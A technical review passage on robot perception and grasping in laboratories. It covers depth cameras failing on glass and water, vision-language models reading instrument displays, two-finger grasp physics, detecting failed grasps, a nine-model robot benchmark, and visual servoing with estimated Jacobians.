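Time-of-flight cameras measure how long light takes to reach a surface and return. One millimetre of distance changes that time by less than 7 picoseconds, which is hard to measure directly. Many cameras therefore vary the brightness of their light in a steady cycle and measure how far the returning cycle lags behind. At 100 million cycles per second, a lag of one full cycle corresponds to a distance of 1.5 m, and 1 mm corresponds to a lag of about a quarter of a degree.

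### Why glass, metal and water defeat them

The stereo formula applies only when the software has matched the right patch and is off by a fraction of a pixel. Suppose the front of an empty beaker is 600 mm away and a printed box stands 100 mm behind it. The glass has almost no texture, so the software matches the print visible through it. The disparity should be 35.4 pixels, but the software finds 30.4, and the camera places the beaker at 700 mm. The error is about 60 times what the formula predicts. Averaging more frames doesn't reduce it, because every frame contains the same wrong match.

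Putting the 5-pixel mismatch into the formula gives an answer of about the right size, but that size depends on what is behind the beaker. Standard quality tests don't reveal the problem either. RealSense measures depth noise by pointing the camera at a flat wall, fitting a plane to the readings and computing how far they scatter around it, so a camera could pass the test and still misplace every beaker on the bench.

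Sometimes the glass and the background both contribute to the same patch, and the match falls somewhere between the two. *When Depth Lies* (2026), a benchmark built around mirrors, notes that a depth image of such a scene can look plausible but put surfaces in the wrong place. This is worse than missing depth values, which software can detect.

Depth cameras that emit their own light need the surface to scatter some of it back. *HDCNet* (2025) explains that glass refracts the light or lets it through, and shiny surfaces deflect it away from the receiver, so depth values are wrong or missing. Time-of-flight cameras also overestimate distances through full vessels, because light takes about a third longer to cross water than air. A wall seen through 50 mm of water appears about 17 mm too far away. *O³Afford* (2025) used a time-of-flight camera that gave much better depth than stereo sensors,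 but it still produced errors on highly reflective and very dark objects. A spill can make a surface harder to measure, because the water film reflects like a mirror and the wet material beneath it usually looks darker.

### Recovering the shape of glassware

A beaker's outline usually stays visible even where its body seems invisible, because glass bends light most strongly near the edges. In *From Transparent Labware Segmentation to Collision Avoidance*, Ding, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a network to trace these outlines, using 3,485 photographs of 21 kinds of laboratory glassware. The network scored 97.8 out of 100 on a measure that accepts a boundary within 2 pixels of the true one, and it processed each image in 7 ms.

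Turning the outlines into positions was much less accurate. A camera on the arm viewed each vessel from 21 to 27 places, and software computed the point closest to all the lines of sight through the outlines' centres. The mean error was 38 mm and the largest was 60.5 mm, mostly in depth. The arm made only small movements, which limits depth accuracy in the same way as a short stereo baseline. The centre of an outline also marks a slightly different physical point from each side. Ding and colleagues surrounded the vessels with boxes large enough to allow for these errors, and the arm avoided the glass in 14 of 15 trials. But the mean error is more than twice the gripper's 16 mm margin for picking up a dish.

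In *TransGraspNet*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made depth images accurate enough for grasping by correcting the images themselves. To get correct depth values for training, they coated glass vessels with an opaque layer and photographed 200 scenes with an ordinary depth camera. Their network uses the vessel's outline to stop depth values from the background spreading into the glass. It cut the typical depth error from 25.4 to 18.1 mm and the error in surface direction from 15.2° to 8.4°. A real arm then picked up, carried and set down the object upright in 48 of 50 attempts in simple scenes and 43 of 50 in clutter. It also carried a half-full flask at 0.5 m/s without spilling.

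An 18 mm error is compatible with a 96% success rate. The error describes individual pixels, whereas the grasp depends on the vessel's centre and axis. The software computes these from all the pixels, so some of the error probably averages out. As the gripper's fingers close, they also push a light vessel towards the middle.

Another approach is to improve the stereo matching. A network trained on many scenes can use highlights, rims and the usual shapes of bottles where simple patch matching has nothing to compare. *ExStereo* (2026) gave a VLA depth computed this way, and the robot lifted glass bottles in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 5 of 20 for the same kind of VLA with colour images only. *StereoPolicy* (2026) gave its network both camera images without computing depth, and the robot hung a glass cup on a peg in only 3 of 20 trials. These results suggest that lifting glass is much closer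 to being solved than placing it precisely. They don't show which method is better, because hanging a cup also requires lining up a small handle.

Training data is scarce because someone has to coat or measure real glass to know where it is. *Trans2Occ* (2026) avoids this by training purely in simulation, and a real robot used its output to grasp beakers, flasks and cylinders. *UA-Depth* (2026) repairs depth images and estimates the uncertainty of each region, giving high values to unreliable areas on glass and metal. An agent could use these estimates to decide when to look again from another side.

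### Measuring how full a vessel is

Liquids are harder to see than their containers, and small errors in locating them matter more. A 100 mL beaker with an inner diameter of 47 mm holds about 1.7 mL per millimetre of height. At a distance of 0.6 m, one pixel of the simulated wrist camera described earlier covers 0.9 mm, so a one-pixel error in locating the liquid's surface changes the volume estimate by about 1.6 mL. For water, that error alone exceeds the pouring task's 1 g tolerance.

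Cameras measure liquid levels more accurately when the liquid is easy to see. In *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (2025), a robot poured dyed water into a clear container. The software selected pixels of the dye's colour, drew a box around them and compared the box's proportions with those of a full container. This gave the fill level to within about 1%, but the method needs a straight-sided container and a liquid that can be dyed without disrupting the experiment, which rules out many experiments.

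For undyed liquids, researchers have built several collections of labelled images. According to *Phase-Interface Instance Segmentation as a Visual Sensor for Laboratory Process Monitoring* (2026), Vector-LabPics has 2,187 images of vessels and their contents, and CTG has 1,548 of transparent instruments, but both are of limited help in tracking the thin boundary between two liquids over time. *Phys-Liquid* (2025) adds 97,200 simulated images of liquids that slosh and tilt as the container moves, each paired with the liquid's exact shape.

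Other sensors can detect a liquid's level when a camera can't see it. *RadarEye* (2026) uses millimetre-wave radar to track the level while a robot pours. *Learning to See Inside Opaque Liquid Containers using Speckle Vibrometry* (2025) plays a two-second sound at sealed containers and measures how their surfaces vibrate. After training on five cans of one kind, its model could classify the fill level of a sixth. Both methods measure level rather than mass, so weighing is usually simpler on a bench that already has a balance.

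### What a camera cannot measure

A better model can extract more from an image, but some quantities are barely visible in an image or not visible at all. For example, a sealed bottle and a leaking one may look the same. The table lists instruments that measure five such quantities and gives the typical precision of ordinary laboratory equipment.

| Quantity | Instrument | Typical precision |
|---|---|---|
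| Mass | Balance | 1 mg, or 0.1 mg for an analytical balance |
| Temperature of a liquid | Platinum resistance probe | About 0.25 °C at 45 °C |
| Seal | Pressure sensor on the closed vessel | A fall of 1 mbar per minute in 100 mL of gas reveals a leak of about 0.1 mL per minute |
| Contact force | Force sensor at the wrist | About 0.1 N, the weight of 10 g |
| Contamination by salts | Conductivity meter | About 0.05 mg of salt per litre of pure water |

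Thermal cameras measure the temperature of the outside of a glass beaker, which may be several degrees cooler than the water inside, because glass blocks the infrared light they detect. No single instrument detects every kind of contamination. A conductivity meter detects dissolved salts but not sugar, most solvents or a trace of DNA. Laboratories therefore run a blank, a sample that should contain none of the suspected contaminants, through the same steps and test it for them.

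### Reading displays, dials and scales

Many bench instruments have no data connection and show their readings only on a display. Xu and colleagues' balance sent its readings through a serial cable, but their hot plate had only a display. During a two-hour hold, a small program the agent had written classified 7,388 photographs of the display and flagged 216 for inspection.

Digital displays are the easiest instruments for models to read. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025) tested 18 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on 1,272 real photographs of measuring instruments. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right on 80% of digital displays, 32% of dials and 22% of linear scales such as rulers and measuring cylinders. It named the correct unit 96% of the time, so it nearly always identified what the instrument measured. Longer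 reasoning hardly improved accuracy, and models sometimes relied on expectation instead of the image. One model answered "10:10" for 73% of the real clock photographs.

Size explains part of the difference. At 0.6 m, a digit 10 mm tall covers about 11 pixels on the camera described above, but the gap between two millimetre marks covers only one. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, found that in small images, seven recent models could read codes half the time when the letters were 6 pixels tall or less. Most services shrink large images before the model receives them, so in a photograph 7,680 pixels wide the letters would have to be 10 to 13 pixels tall. A sharper camera may therefore help little unless the harness first crops the image to the display.

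On a seven-segment display, glare that hides one segment of an "8" can make it look like a "0", a "6" or a "9", all of which are plausible readings. Many LED displays also light their digits rapidly in turn, so a short camera exposure can miss some of them. In an example from *CAD2DMD-SET* (2025), a model mistook a multimeter showing 0.022 V for a digital clock showing 00:22.

Results for reading dials and scales conflict. Google tested its robotics models on gauges, level indicators and digital readouts. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports a success rate of 23% for the previous version and 86% for the new one, rising to 93% when the model could zoom in and run code to measure proportions. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that its successor also reads rulers and liquid thermometers. However, in *InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li and colleagues,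 2026), the best of 24 models gave the right value and unit in only 25.7% of 2,922 real industrial scenes. *Tiny Scales, Great Challenges* (Jin, 2026) reports 42.6% for the best model on reading scales and 97.4% for people.

These scores come from different models and photographs. Shen and colleagues used gauges obscured by haze, oil stains and reflections, often photographed from an angle. Combinations of such disturbances accounted for 37% of the wrong values. A laboratory can avoid most of these disturbances by fixing a camera straight in front of the instrument. Google's score rose by 63 percentage points from one model version to the next, so a large part of the problem lay in the model. That counts against the stronger bottleneck claim, at least for instruments in clear view of a camera.

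Moving needles are harder to read. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) gave four models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families videos of three gauges whose readings changed steadily, with a digital stopwatch in view. The models read the stopwatch almost perfectly but failed to follow the gauges. Their readings often stayed flat or rose in steps, as if the models had examined only a few frames. Only GPT-5.4 met the required accuracy, and only in two configurations of one gauge. Newer models may do better, but a robot that can wait for the needle to settle doesn't need to read it while it is moving.

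A wrong reading does more harm if the model states it confidently. In Vohra and Xu's tests on small details in ordinary photographs, Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43–48% of the cases where the detail was lost, compared with 5–9% for Claude models. A harness can take a second photograph when a model expresses uncertainty, but catching a confident mistake requires another check, such as comparing the reading with the previous one.

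Some experiments have no scale to read. In *Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories* (Lopez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026), models aligned mirrors by watching the light on a camera. With written guidance for each task, the models could estimate how the image responded to each adjustment and move a mirror to resolve an ambiguous view.

### Cameras compared with dedicated sensors

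*Vision-Language Models as Universal Closed-Loop Sensors for Laboratory Instruments* (Joshi, Doloi and colleagues, 2026) tested a camera where engineers would normally use a dedicated sensor. A motor turned the volume dial of a hand-held pipette. Slack in the gears and friction made the setting wrong by 0.56 µL on average and by up to 2.6 µL, for targets of 20 to 100 µL. A model then read the pipette's display after each adjustment and sent the motor a correction. The display reached the target every time, after one to five readings. The same prompt worked on pipettes from three manufacturers, and only the camera mount had to change.

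The camera and mount cost about $20, and each reading cost about $0.00025. The reading cost is negligible for setting a pipette, but one reading per second would cost about $22 a day, more than the hardware. The other prices and speeds below are rough figures for common parts.

| Sensor | Cost | Speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and vision-language model | $20, plus $0.00025 per reading | Often a second or more per reading | A plausible but wrong number |
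| Encoder, which measures a shaft's rotation | $10 to several hundred | Thousands of readings per second | Misses slack between the shaft and the part that matters |
| Load cell, which converts force into a voltage | $10 to several hundred | Ten to thousands of readings per second | Drifts with temperature and picks up vibration |
| Limit switch, which closes at one position | A few dollars | Milliseconds | Sticks, and detects only that position |

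The dedicated sensors are better for anything that must react quickly, such as stopping a motor before it hits something. Their errors are also easier to bound, because an encoder with 4,000 counts per turn can't be wrong by a factor of ten. But someone has to fit each sensor to a particular machine, and an encoder on the motor would have missed the slack in Joshi and colleagues' gears, whereas the camera photographed the display itself. The camera seems the better choice for slow adjustments to instruments that a laboratory already owns, ideally with a cheap limit switch to stop the motor if the model misreads the display.

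### From the volume on the display to the volume delivered

A pipette set to 100 µL may deliver a different volume. In most pipettes and many liquid handlers, a piston moves air, which draws up the liquid, and the manufacturer sets the scale for water. Thicker liquids flow into the tip more slowly, so the tip takes up too little if it leaves the liquid too soon. They also leave a film on the wall when the tip empties. Liquids that wet plastic well, such as ethanol, can also leave a film or creep up the outside of the tip. Ethanol also evaporates into the trapped air, which expands and makes the tip drip. Bubbles take up space that should hold liquid.

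Weighing corrects the steady part of these errors. Suppose a machine dispenses a half-and-half mixture of glycerol and water by weight, which is about six times as viscous as water and has a density of 1.126 mg/µL. At a setting of 100 µL, ten dispenses weigh 105.8 mg on average, so the delivered volume is 105.8 / 1.126 = 94.0 µL. At 200 µL, the average is 213.9 mg, or 190.0 µL. A straight line through the two points is

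*V*<sub>delivered</sub> = 0.96 *V*<sub>set</sub> − 2.0 µL.

To deliver 100 µL, the machine must be set to (100 + 2.0) / 0.96 ≈ 106.3 µL. Liquid handlers store these corrections, along with flow speeds and waiting times, in a "liquid class" for each type of liquid. A careful calibration also limits evaporation and corrects for air buoyancy, which changes the result by about 0.1%.

The agent must divide by the liquid's own density. If it used the density of water instead, it would get 106 µL, conclude that the machine delivers too much and lower the setting, roughly doubling the error. Joshi and colleagues' camera would not have detected the 6 µL shortfall in this example, because the display would read 100 throughout. The camera removed only the error in the setting, which averaged about half a microlitre.

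A balance's resolution limits how precisely it can measure small dispenses. On a balance that reads to 1 mg, one step is 1% of the mass of a 100 µL dispense of water but 10% of a 10 µL dispense. Weighing ten 10 µL dispenses together brings the step back to 1% of the total, but this gives only their average and doesn't show how much they vary.

A correction factor cannot correct for a bubble that appears in one dispense out of fifty. To catch it, the machine has to weigh each dispense as it happens. If a bubble displaces 10 µL of the glycerol mixture, the reading falls short by about 11 mg, which a balance that reads to 1 mg can easily detect.

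## Why grasps fail and how a robot can tell

Even when the software has located a beaker to within a few millimetres, the robot still has to grasp it. The standard tool is a parallel-jaw gripper, which has two fingers that close towards each other. Once the fingers touch the glass, whether the grasp holds depends on friction, force and the shape of the contact.

### What a two-finger grasp needs

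The fingers have to pass on either side of the object without touching it. *Pipette* (2026), a simulation platform for wet-lab robots, includes a task in which an arm places a centrifuge tube on a balance. The arm grips the tube from the side because later steps such as pouring usually require it, but this leaves little room between the gripper, the table and the tube's wall. If the approach is slightly off, a finger pushes the tube before the grip closes, and the tube tips, rolls or shifts.

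Whether a bumped tube slides or topples depends on how high the finger touches it. Sliding it takes a force of μ*mg*, where *mg* is the tube's weight and μ is the coefficient of friction between the tube and the bench. If the finger pushes at height *h*, the tube topples before it slides when μ*h* is greater than the radius of its base. For a base 30 mm wide and μ = 0.3, this happens when *h* is above 50 mm, so a touch near the cap of a tall tube knocks it over, while a touch below 50 mm only slides it.

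The two contacts also have to oppose each other. A finger presses on a surface along the normal, the direction at right angles to it, and friction lets the total force lean away from the normal by up to arctan μ, where μ is now the coefficient of friction between finger and object. The finger slides if the line of the squeeze falls outside this range of directions, called the friction cone. MIT's *Robotic Manipulation*, a set of course notes, therefore recommends looking for two patches of surface that face in opposite directions along the same line. Its scoring method also rejects any grasp in which the gripper would hit something, and favours hand orientations that the arm can reach easily.

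Suppose a gripper reaches sideways for an upright round cap 12 mm across, and the fingertips stop short of its widest line. They then close on the near half of the curve, which pushes the cap forward and can launch it out of the grip. With μ = 0.5, the friction cone extends 26.6° on each side of the normal, and the cap escapes if the fingertips stop more than 2.7 mm short. The 5.7 mm position error in the earlier budget would be more than enough to cause this.

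Friction must also carry the load. If each finger presses with force *F*, it can hold up to μ*F*, so the gripper can lift a mass *m* with upward acceleration *a* only if

2μ*F* ≥ *m*(*g* + *a*).

For a steady hold, this gives a maximum load mass of 2μ*F*/*g*, as in Bennewitz, Dengler and Menon's *Object Manipulation*, a lecture from the University of Bonn. A 100 mL beaker holding 100 g of water has a mass of about 150 g. If the arm lifts it with an acceleration of 1 m/s², the load is 1.6 N. With an illustrative μ of 0.5 for dry glass, each finger has to press with 1.6 N. If soap reduces μ to 0.1, this rises to 8.1 N. A glass beaker can withstand that force, but a thin plastic cup may buckle.

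Squeezing harder doesn't always stop an object from slipping. The walls of a conical flask lean inwards, perhaps 16° from the vertical, so fingers that close on them also push the flask downwards. The grip works only if the coefficient of friction, μ, is at least tan 16° ≈ 0.29. A soapy flask will slide out however hard the gripper squeezes, unless the robot holds it by the neck.

Nobody can look up the friction coefficient μ for a wet vessel with much confidence. Tiwari, Tolpekina and colleagues (2020), in *Rubber adhesion and friction*, found that water can greatly weaken the adhesion between rubber and glass while reducing sliding friction only slightly, because the small areas that actually touch may stay dry. Their repeated measurements on smooth glass also varied considerably under nominally identical conditions. Qatmeera, Bajjaly and Kasem (2024), in *Frictional Properties of Biomimetic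 Micro-Hexagonal-Textured Surfaces Interacting with Soft Counterfaces*, found that silicone pads patterned with tiny hexagons had up to 13 times the static friction of flat pads on wet glass, although the flat pads gripped better on dry surfaces. The right fingertips can therefore greatly improve a robot's grip on wet glass, but the robot will still have to find out during the lift whether the grip is strong enough.

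A firm grip can still let the object rotate. Two small contacts can't resist twisting about the line that joins them, so a beaker gripped away from its centre of mass may swing and spill. Soft fingertips help because they touch the object over an area. Tests that count only successful lifts can miss this problem. When Hu and colleagues tested a standard grasp planner on opaque objects, it succeeded in 94% of attempts, but on average its preferred grasps were tilted by 22.5° and lay 35 mm from the object's centre. Their own scoring method raised success only to 98%, but it reduced the tilt to 3.8° and the offset to 8.5 mm. For pouring or for inserting a tube into a rack, the reductions in tilt and offset probably matter more than the higher success rate.

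A grasp can fail from too much force as well as too little. In Wang, Kamat and Bhansali's *SAFE* (2026), a real gripper used either a weak or a strong fixed motor current. The weak setting lifted all ten eggshells but failed with every bottle of hand soap, while the strong setting lifted nearly all the soap bottles but broke every eggshell. For the same reason, no single preset will suit a laboratory that handles both full bottles and thin plastic dishes.

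### Nine models on one robot

To see how often language models run into these problems, Leet and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same real two-armed robot. The six tasks were stacking bowls, storing objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing up bottles. They aren't laboratory tasks, but capping a pen and handling bottles come close. Some models ran with several settings for reasoning effort or speed, which made 15 configurations. Each configuration had 20 trials per task, for 1,800 trials in total.

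The score gave credit for partial progress. In the safe task, each of three objects in the safe was worth 25%, and closing the lid brought the total to 100%. Each trial kept its highest score even if the model later undid its work. GPT-6 Astra graded the trials from camera footage. It was also one of the nine models tested, which isn't ideal, although it didn't come first.

The weaker models wasted many actions on bad grasps. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its attempts and GPT-6 Sol in 59%, compared with 32–39% for Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.1 Sol was in between, at 46%. Claude Opus 5 missed only 33% of the time, but it took an average of 6.7 actions to position the gripper. At that rate, its limit of 40 actions would allow about six grasps and nothing else. It also tended to overestimate how wide objects were, and in 19% of its attempts it specified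 an opening that often left the fingers too far apart to hold anything.

The strongest models had mean scores of 45–48%. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest at 48.4%, and Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting was 0.13 points behind. These scores came mostly from steady partial progress, and models seldom finished a task. They usually knew what to do next and how to recover from a failed action, so Leet and colleagues think a larger action limit would almost certainly raise completion rates.

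Leet and colleagues fitted a trend only to models that set a new record, and estimate that the best score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026 (95% confidence interval 36.1 to 59.5 days). Much of the uncertainty comes from whether Argon really beat Opus 5.5, since without that record the estimate falls to about 42 days. Four months is a short period for a trend, and a score of 48% can double only once more before it reaches the maximum. Still, the improvement is hard to dispute. The highest speed rose from 12.4 to 54.4 completed subtasks per hour, and the lowest cost per subtask fell from $2.36 to $0.38, although different models set these records. Argon, the top scorer, was also the slowest, at 7.1 subtasks per hour.

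When stronger models scored badly, it was usually because they made a mistake they couldn't undo. Models knocked objects off the table, bumped the safe shut before everything was inside, and squeezed the pen lid on its curved surface so that it shot out of reach. In a laboratory, spilling a sample would be another such mistake.

The bottle task failed for a different reason. The bottles were so far from the base that the arm had to stretch almost straight to reach them, which left few possible gripper orientations. The software also limited the gripper's pitch to about 34° either way. Across 180 trials, the models stood one bottle upright six times and never stood up two. A person arranging the bench could have moved the bottles closer. The models could also have dragged them closer before lifting them, but they often failed to find strategies like this.

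### The bowl that felt like nothing

The bowls in the stacking task were wider than the gripper could open. All nine models recognised this and decided to pinch the side wall. The wall was so thin that the gripper reported an opening of 0.02 to 0.05, on a scale where 1 is fully open, whether it had pinched the wall or closed on nothing. The only reliable check of the grasp was to try lifting the bowl.

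The stronger models consistently did this. The weaker ones often misread the number, let go of bowls they were holding securely and used up their actions grasping them again. All five stronger models completed the task in at least 70% of trials, and none of the four weaker models did so in more than 25%. The stronger models were also better at recognising and correcting for the arm's sag and for parallax, the apparent shift of an object when a camera views it from a different place.

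This is evidence against the stronger version of the bottleneck claim, that improving the bench would help more than improving the model. With the same robot, cameras and tasks, changing the model cut the rate of empty grasps by almost half. The better models had no extra sensor and got the missing information by moving the arm. But Leet and colleagues didn't test giving the weaker models a touch sensor, which might have detected an empty grasp without a lift. Their experiment therefore shows that a better model can make up for a poor sensor, but not which improvement would help more.

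These results fit the weaker version well, that most runs fail even though the list of steps was correct. A small simulated experiment in *Labference* (2026) also fits it. A robot had to read a balance, work out how much mass was missing and add the right one of four weights. A system driven by a GPT model chose correctly in all ten trials but completed only eight. In the failures, the weight slipped or fell from the robot's grasp, and one example shows it tilted between the fingers. By contrast, two VLAs trained for the task chose the right weight in only 20% and 18% of 50 trials each, no better than picking at random, but sometimes delivered the wrong weight to the balance without difficulty.

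Outside the laboratory, *A Real-World Grasping-in-Clutter Performance Evaluation Benchmark for Robotic Food Waste Sorting* (2026) attributes 11% of a rigid gripper's failures to perception and none to errors in executing the motion. The rest were physical, such as collisions, slips and surfaces that didn't fit the fingers. These categories overlap, because a small error in the estimated pose can cause a collision.

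### Detecting a bad grasp

Different failures show up in different signals.

| Failure | Common cause | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Tipped tube | A finger touches it during the approach | Contact before the expected position |
| Slipping lid | The fingers grip too weakly | Vibration at the fingertips |
| Launched cap | The fingers close to one side of its widest line | The fingers close completely |
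| Crushed plastic dish | The grip is too strong for the material | An opening smaller than the dish |

**Finger opening** is the easiest signal to obtain, because most electric grippers already measure it. *Structured Pneumatic Fingerpads for Actively Tunable Grip Friction* (2025) describes the Robotiq 2F-85 as closing until it reaches a set width or until the force on its fingers indicates an object. If the gripper stops at 50 mm around a 50 mm beaker, it is probably holding the beaker. The same check is nearly useless for a beaker held by its rim, a sheet of weighing paper or a microscope coverslip, because the fingers close almost completely whether or not they hold the object. A robot can often avoid this problem by gripping a thicker part.

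**Motor effort** rises when the fingers meet resistance, but the gears determine how long it stays informative. *Stable In-hand Manipulation for a Lightweight Four-motor Prosthetic Hand* (2026) describes a hand whose motors can't easily be turned backwards by outside forces, so the fingers keep their position without a sustained high current. A sudden rise in current marks the first contact, and the finger's angle at that moment gives the object's width. After that, the current can't be used to monitor the hold.

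Wang, Hosseinzadeh and Dayoub (2026), in *A Physical Agentic Loop for Language-Guided Grasping with Execution-State Monitoring*, combined readings of motor effort and finger closure on a real mobile robot. Their monitor, Watchdog, waits for the readings to settle and uses a very small lift to rule out cases where the fingers touch something without holding it. It detected 43 of 50 empty grasps and wrongly reported 5 of 50 good grasps as empty. After an empty grasp, the robot tries once more and then asks a person for help.

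How useful this accuracy is depends on how often the robot misses. If a third of all grasps close on nothing, as with the stronger models in Leet and colleagues' tests, about 7% of the grasps that Watchdog accepts would be empty and about one in five of its alarms would be false. Each false alarm could make the robot release something it was holding properly. If 64% of grasps close on nothing, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, 22% of the accepted grasps would be empty. These estimates assume that Watchdog would perform equally well on another robot, which may be optimistic for thin-walled objects.

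Touch sensing can reveal a bad grasp before the object leaves the bench. In the cluttered scenes of *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026), a robot using only vision often detected a poor grasp only when the lift failed, and then had to start again. With force and touch sensors, it detected weak or uneven contact and adjusted its grip before lifting. Among successful attempts, the version with touch was faster on average in all five test conditions. For an open beaker, the larger benefit would be avoiding the spill from a failed lift.

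Touch sensors can be inexpensive. The SAFE gripper has two thin plastic films on one finger that pick up vibrations, and its sensing parts cost about $84, compared with $355 to $510 for two commercial touch sensors. A small classifier labels half a second of data at a time as slipping, breaking or neither. Its performance is measured by F1 score, which penalises both missed events and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With motor signals alone, the classifier scored 0.75 for slips and 0.58 for fractures. Adding the films raised the scores to 0.92 and 0.85.

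The controller uses this information to search for the right force. It closes gently, tries a short lift and, if the object slips, returns to the bench and grips again with 1.2 times the current. Four such steps double the current. This method succeeded in 42 of 46 trials, compared with 33 for the fixed weak grip and 28 for the fixed strong one. It also worked on a soap-coated glass beaker, although the training data contained no glass. The robot lifted the beaker in all seven trials at a weight of about 50 g and in 7 of 11 at about 167 g. One of these grasps took 13 test lifts, which would be slow in a long procedure.

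The films detect a crack only after it forms, so they can limit damage but not prevent it. Wang, Kamat and Bhansali trained the fracture detector on eggshells and potato chips, which break with a sharp burst of vibration. A brittle polystyrene dish might do the same, but a soft plastic cup may fold without a burst, and the gap between the gripper's fingers would probably reveal that sooner.

**Images taken before and after a lift** can show whether the robot has picked up the right object, which no signal in the gripper can show. Comparing them is also easier than judging a grip from one picture. A camera may not clearly show whether glass is between the fingers, but it can usually show whether the beaker's original spot is empty. The agent at Notre Dame relied on this kind of test.

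Judging a finished attempt from images alone is much harder for general models. In *LabRobFail*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated chemistry tasks with deliberately added faults, including slippery vessels and grippers that failed to close. They gave models a grid of pictures from several moments and cameras, and asked whether anything had gone wrong. Seven general models were right in 47–60% of cases, close to chance. GPT-5.4, the newest, scored 52%, although several stronger models have appeared since. A small model they trained on such failures reached 91%, but only 71% when both the objects and the scene were new.

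Detecting a failure helps only if the robot can act on it. When the trained model supervised two robot policies and sent them corrections, success rates rose by 4 to 16 percentage points across eight combinations of policy and task. The largest gain was in pouring with one policy, from 8 to 12 successes in 25 trials. With the other policy, successes in picking up an object rose from 19 to 21, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

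## Feedback during a motion and the cost of slow models

A robot can also measure how far the gripper is from its target while the arm is moving, and correct an error before it ruins the grasp. These measurements don't have to be very accurate, so feedback can replace much of the careful calibration described earlier. But a language model usually needs seconds to produce each correction.

### Steering by the error in the image

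Visual servoing moves an arm by repeatedly reducing an error measured in camera images. Let *s* be the gripper's pixel coordinates and *s*<sub>goal</sub> the coordinates it would have at the target, so that the error is *e* = *s* − *s*<sub>goal</sub>. The image Jacobian *J* is the matrix that links a small arm movement Δ*x* to the resulting pixel shift:

Δ*s* ≈ *J* Δ*x*.

Each column of *J* gives the image shift for one unit of movement in one direction. If a fixed camera looks straight down from a distance *Z*, moving the gripper sideways by 1 mm shifts its image by *f*/*Z* pixels. With a focal length *f* of 660 pixels and a distance of 600 mm, that is 1.1 pixels. Moving the gripper up or down hardly shifts its image near the centre of the frame, so this camera can't guide the descent.

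Chaumette, Hutchinson and Corke (2016), in *Visual Servoing*, derive the standard rule for turning the error into a motion:

*v* = −λ *Ĵ*<sup>+</sup> *e*.

The velocity *v* is minus a gain λ times the pseudoinverse of the Jacobian times the image error. The hat on *Ĵ* marks an estimate, because nobody knows the exact Jacobian of a real system. The pseudoinverse does the job of an inverse for matrices that aren't square. This is the usual case, since a gripper can move in six ways and a point in an image has only two coordinates. Combining the rule with the definition of *J* gives

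d*e*/d*t* = −λ *J Ĵ*<sup>+</sup> *e*.

If the estimate is perfect and the image contains enough information, *J Ĵ*<sup>+</sup> is the identity matrix and the error shrinks exponentially. The error still shrinks with a rough estimate, as long as each correction is in roughly the right direction.

Suppose the gripper is 10 mm to the side of its target, which is 11 pixels in the image, but the software uses a camera distance of 480 mm instead of the true 600 mm. It therefore calculates a scale of 1.375 pixels per millimetre and moves the arm by 11 / 1.375 = 8 mm. In open loop, this 20% scale error leaves 2 mm uncorrected. In closed loop, a second image shows an error of 2.2 pixels, the software moves the arm by another 1.6 mm, and 0.4 mm remains. Each correction leaves a fifth of the previous error, without anyone needing to discover that the distance is wrong. After the second move, the camera's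 resolution limits further correction, because 0.4 mm is less than half a pixel.

For this reason a coarse approximation of the camera's pose is generally good enough, as Chaumette explains in *Robot Visual Control* (2019). The choice of measurement can make the loop even less sensitive to calibration. In *Active Observation for Robust Visual Servoing in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Hu, Cheng and colleagues locate the gripper and the target in the same depth-camera image and use only the difference between their positions. If the camera's recorded position is off by 3 cm, both points are off by the same amount, and the difference is still right. An error in the camera's orientation doesn't cancel, but its effect shrinks as the gripper approaches the target. A 3° error shifts the correction by about 5 mm when the gripper is 100 mm away and by about 1 mm at 20 mm.

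A robot can also measure the Jacobian itself. It nudges the arm in one direction at a time and records how far the gripper shifts in the image, and each nudge supplies one column. Later movements can keep the estimate up to date. The Broyden update, one common method, compares the predicted pixel shift with the observed one and changes *Ĵ* just enough to explain the difference:

*Ĵ*<sub>new</sub> = *Ĵ* + (Δ*s* − *Ĵ* Δ*x*) Δ*x*<sup>T</sup> / (Δ*x*<sup>T</sup>Δ*x*).

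*Rapid Learning of Dexterous In-Hand Pen Writing through Real-Time Jacobian Estimation* (2026) traces its estimation method to Hosoda and Asada, whose method gradually discounts older movements, which helps if the camera has since moved. *DIJE* (2025) notes that many such methods are limited in practice because they need a marker or another known point on the robot to follow.

Hwang, Seo and Won (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action*, tested how much these measurements matter. Before a task, their simulated robot makes small test motions to measure how each command moves the tool centre point, and it estimates the camera's geometry by watching its own fingertips. When they rotated the frame in which the arm receives its commands by 90°, the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 episodes after recalibrating, but in none with its old calibration. With a different gripper, the old calibration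 did about as well as a new one, with 17 successes compared with 15. The first calibration took 3,300 to 5,700 simulator steps in the two cases they measured, but checking for drift before a later task took only about 90. A real robot could probably do such a check before every run.

The result at 90° follows from the servo rule. If the estimated directions are wrong by an angle θ in the plane of the bench, the distance to the target shrinks at the rate λ cos θ. At 60° the arm still reaches the target, but half as fast. At 90° the rate is zero and the gripper circles the target. Beyond 90° it moves away.

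### Errors that another look can't correct

At 180°, the Jacobian has the wrong sign. This mistake is easy to make because, as Chaumette notes, the same arm movement shifts the image in opposite directions depending on whether the camera is mounted on the hand or stands beside the bench. If a program written for one arrangement runs on the other, each full correction doubles the error, from 10 mm to 20 mm to 40 mm. No positive gain can fix this, but one small test move reveals it because the error grows instead of shrinking.

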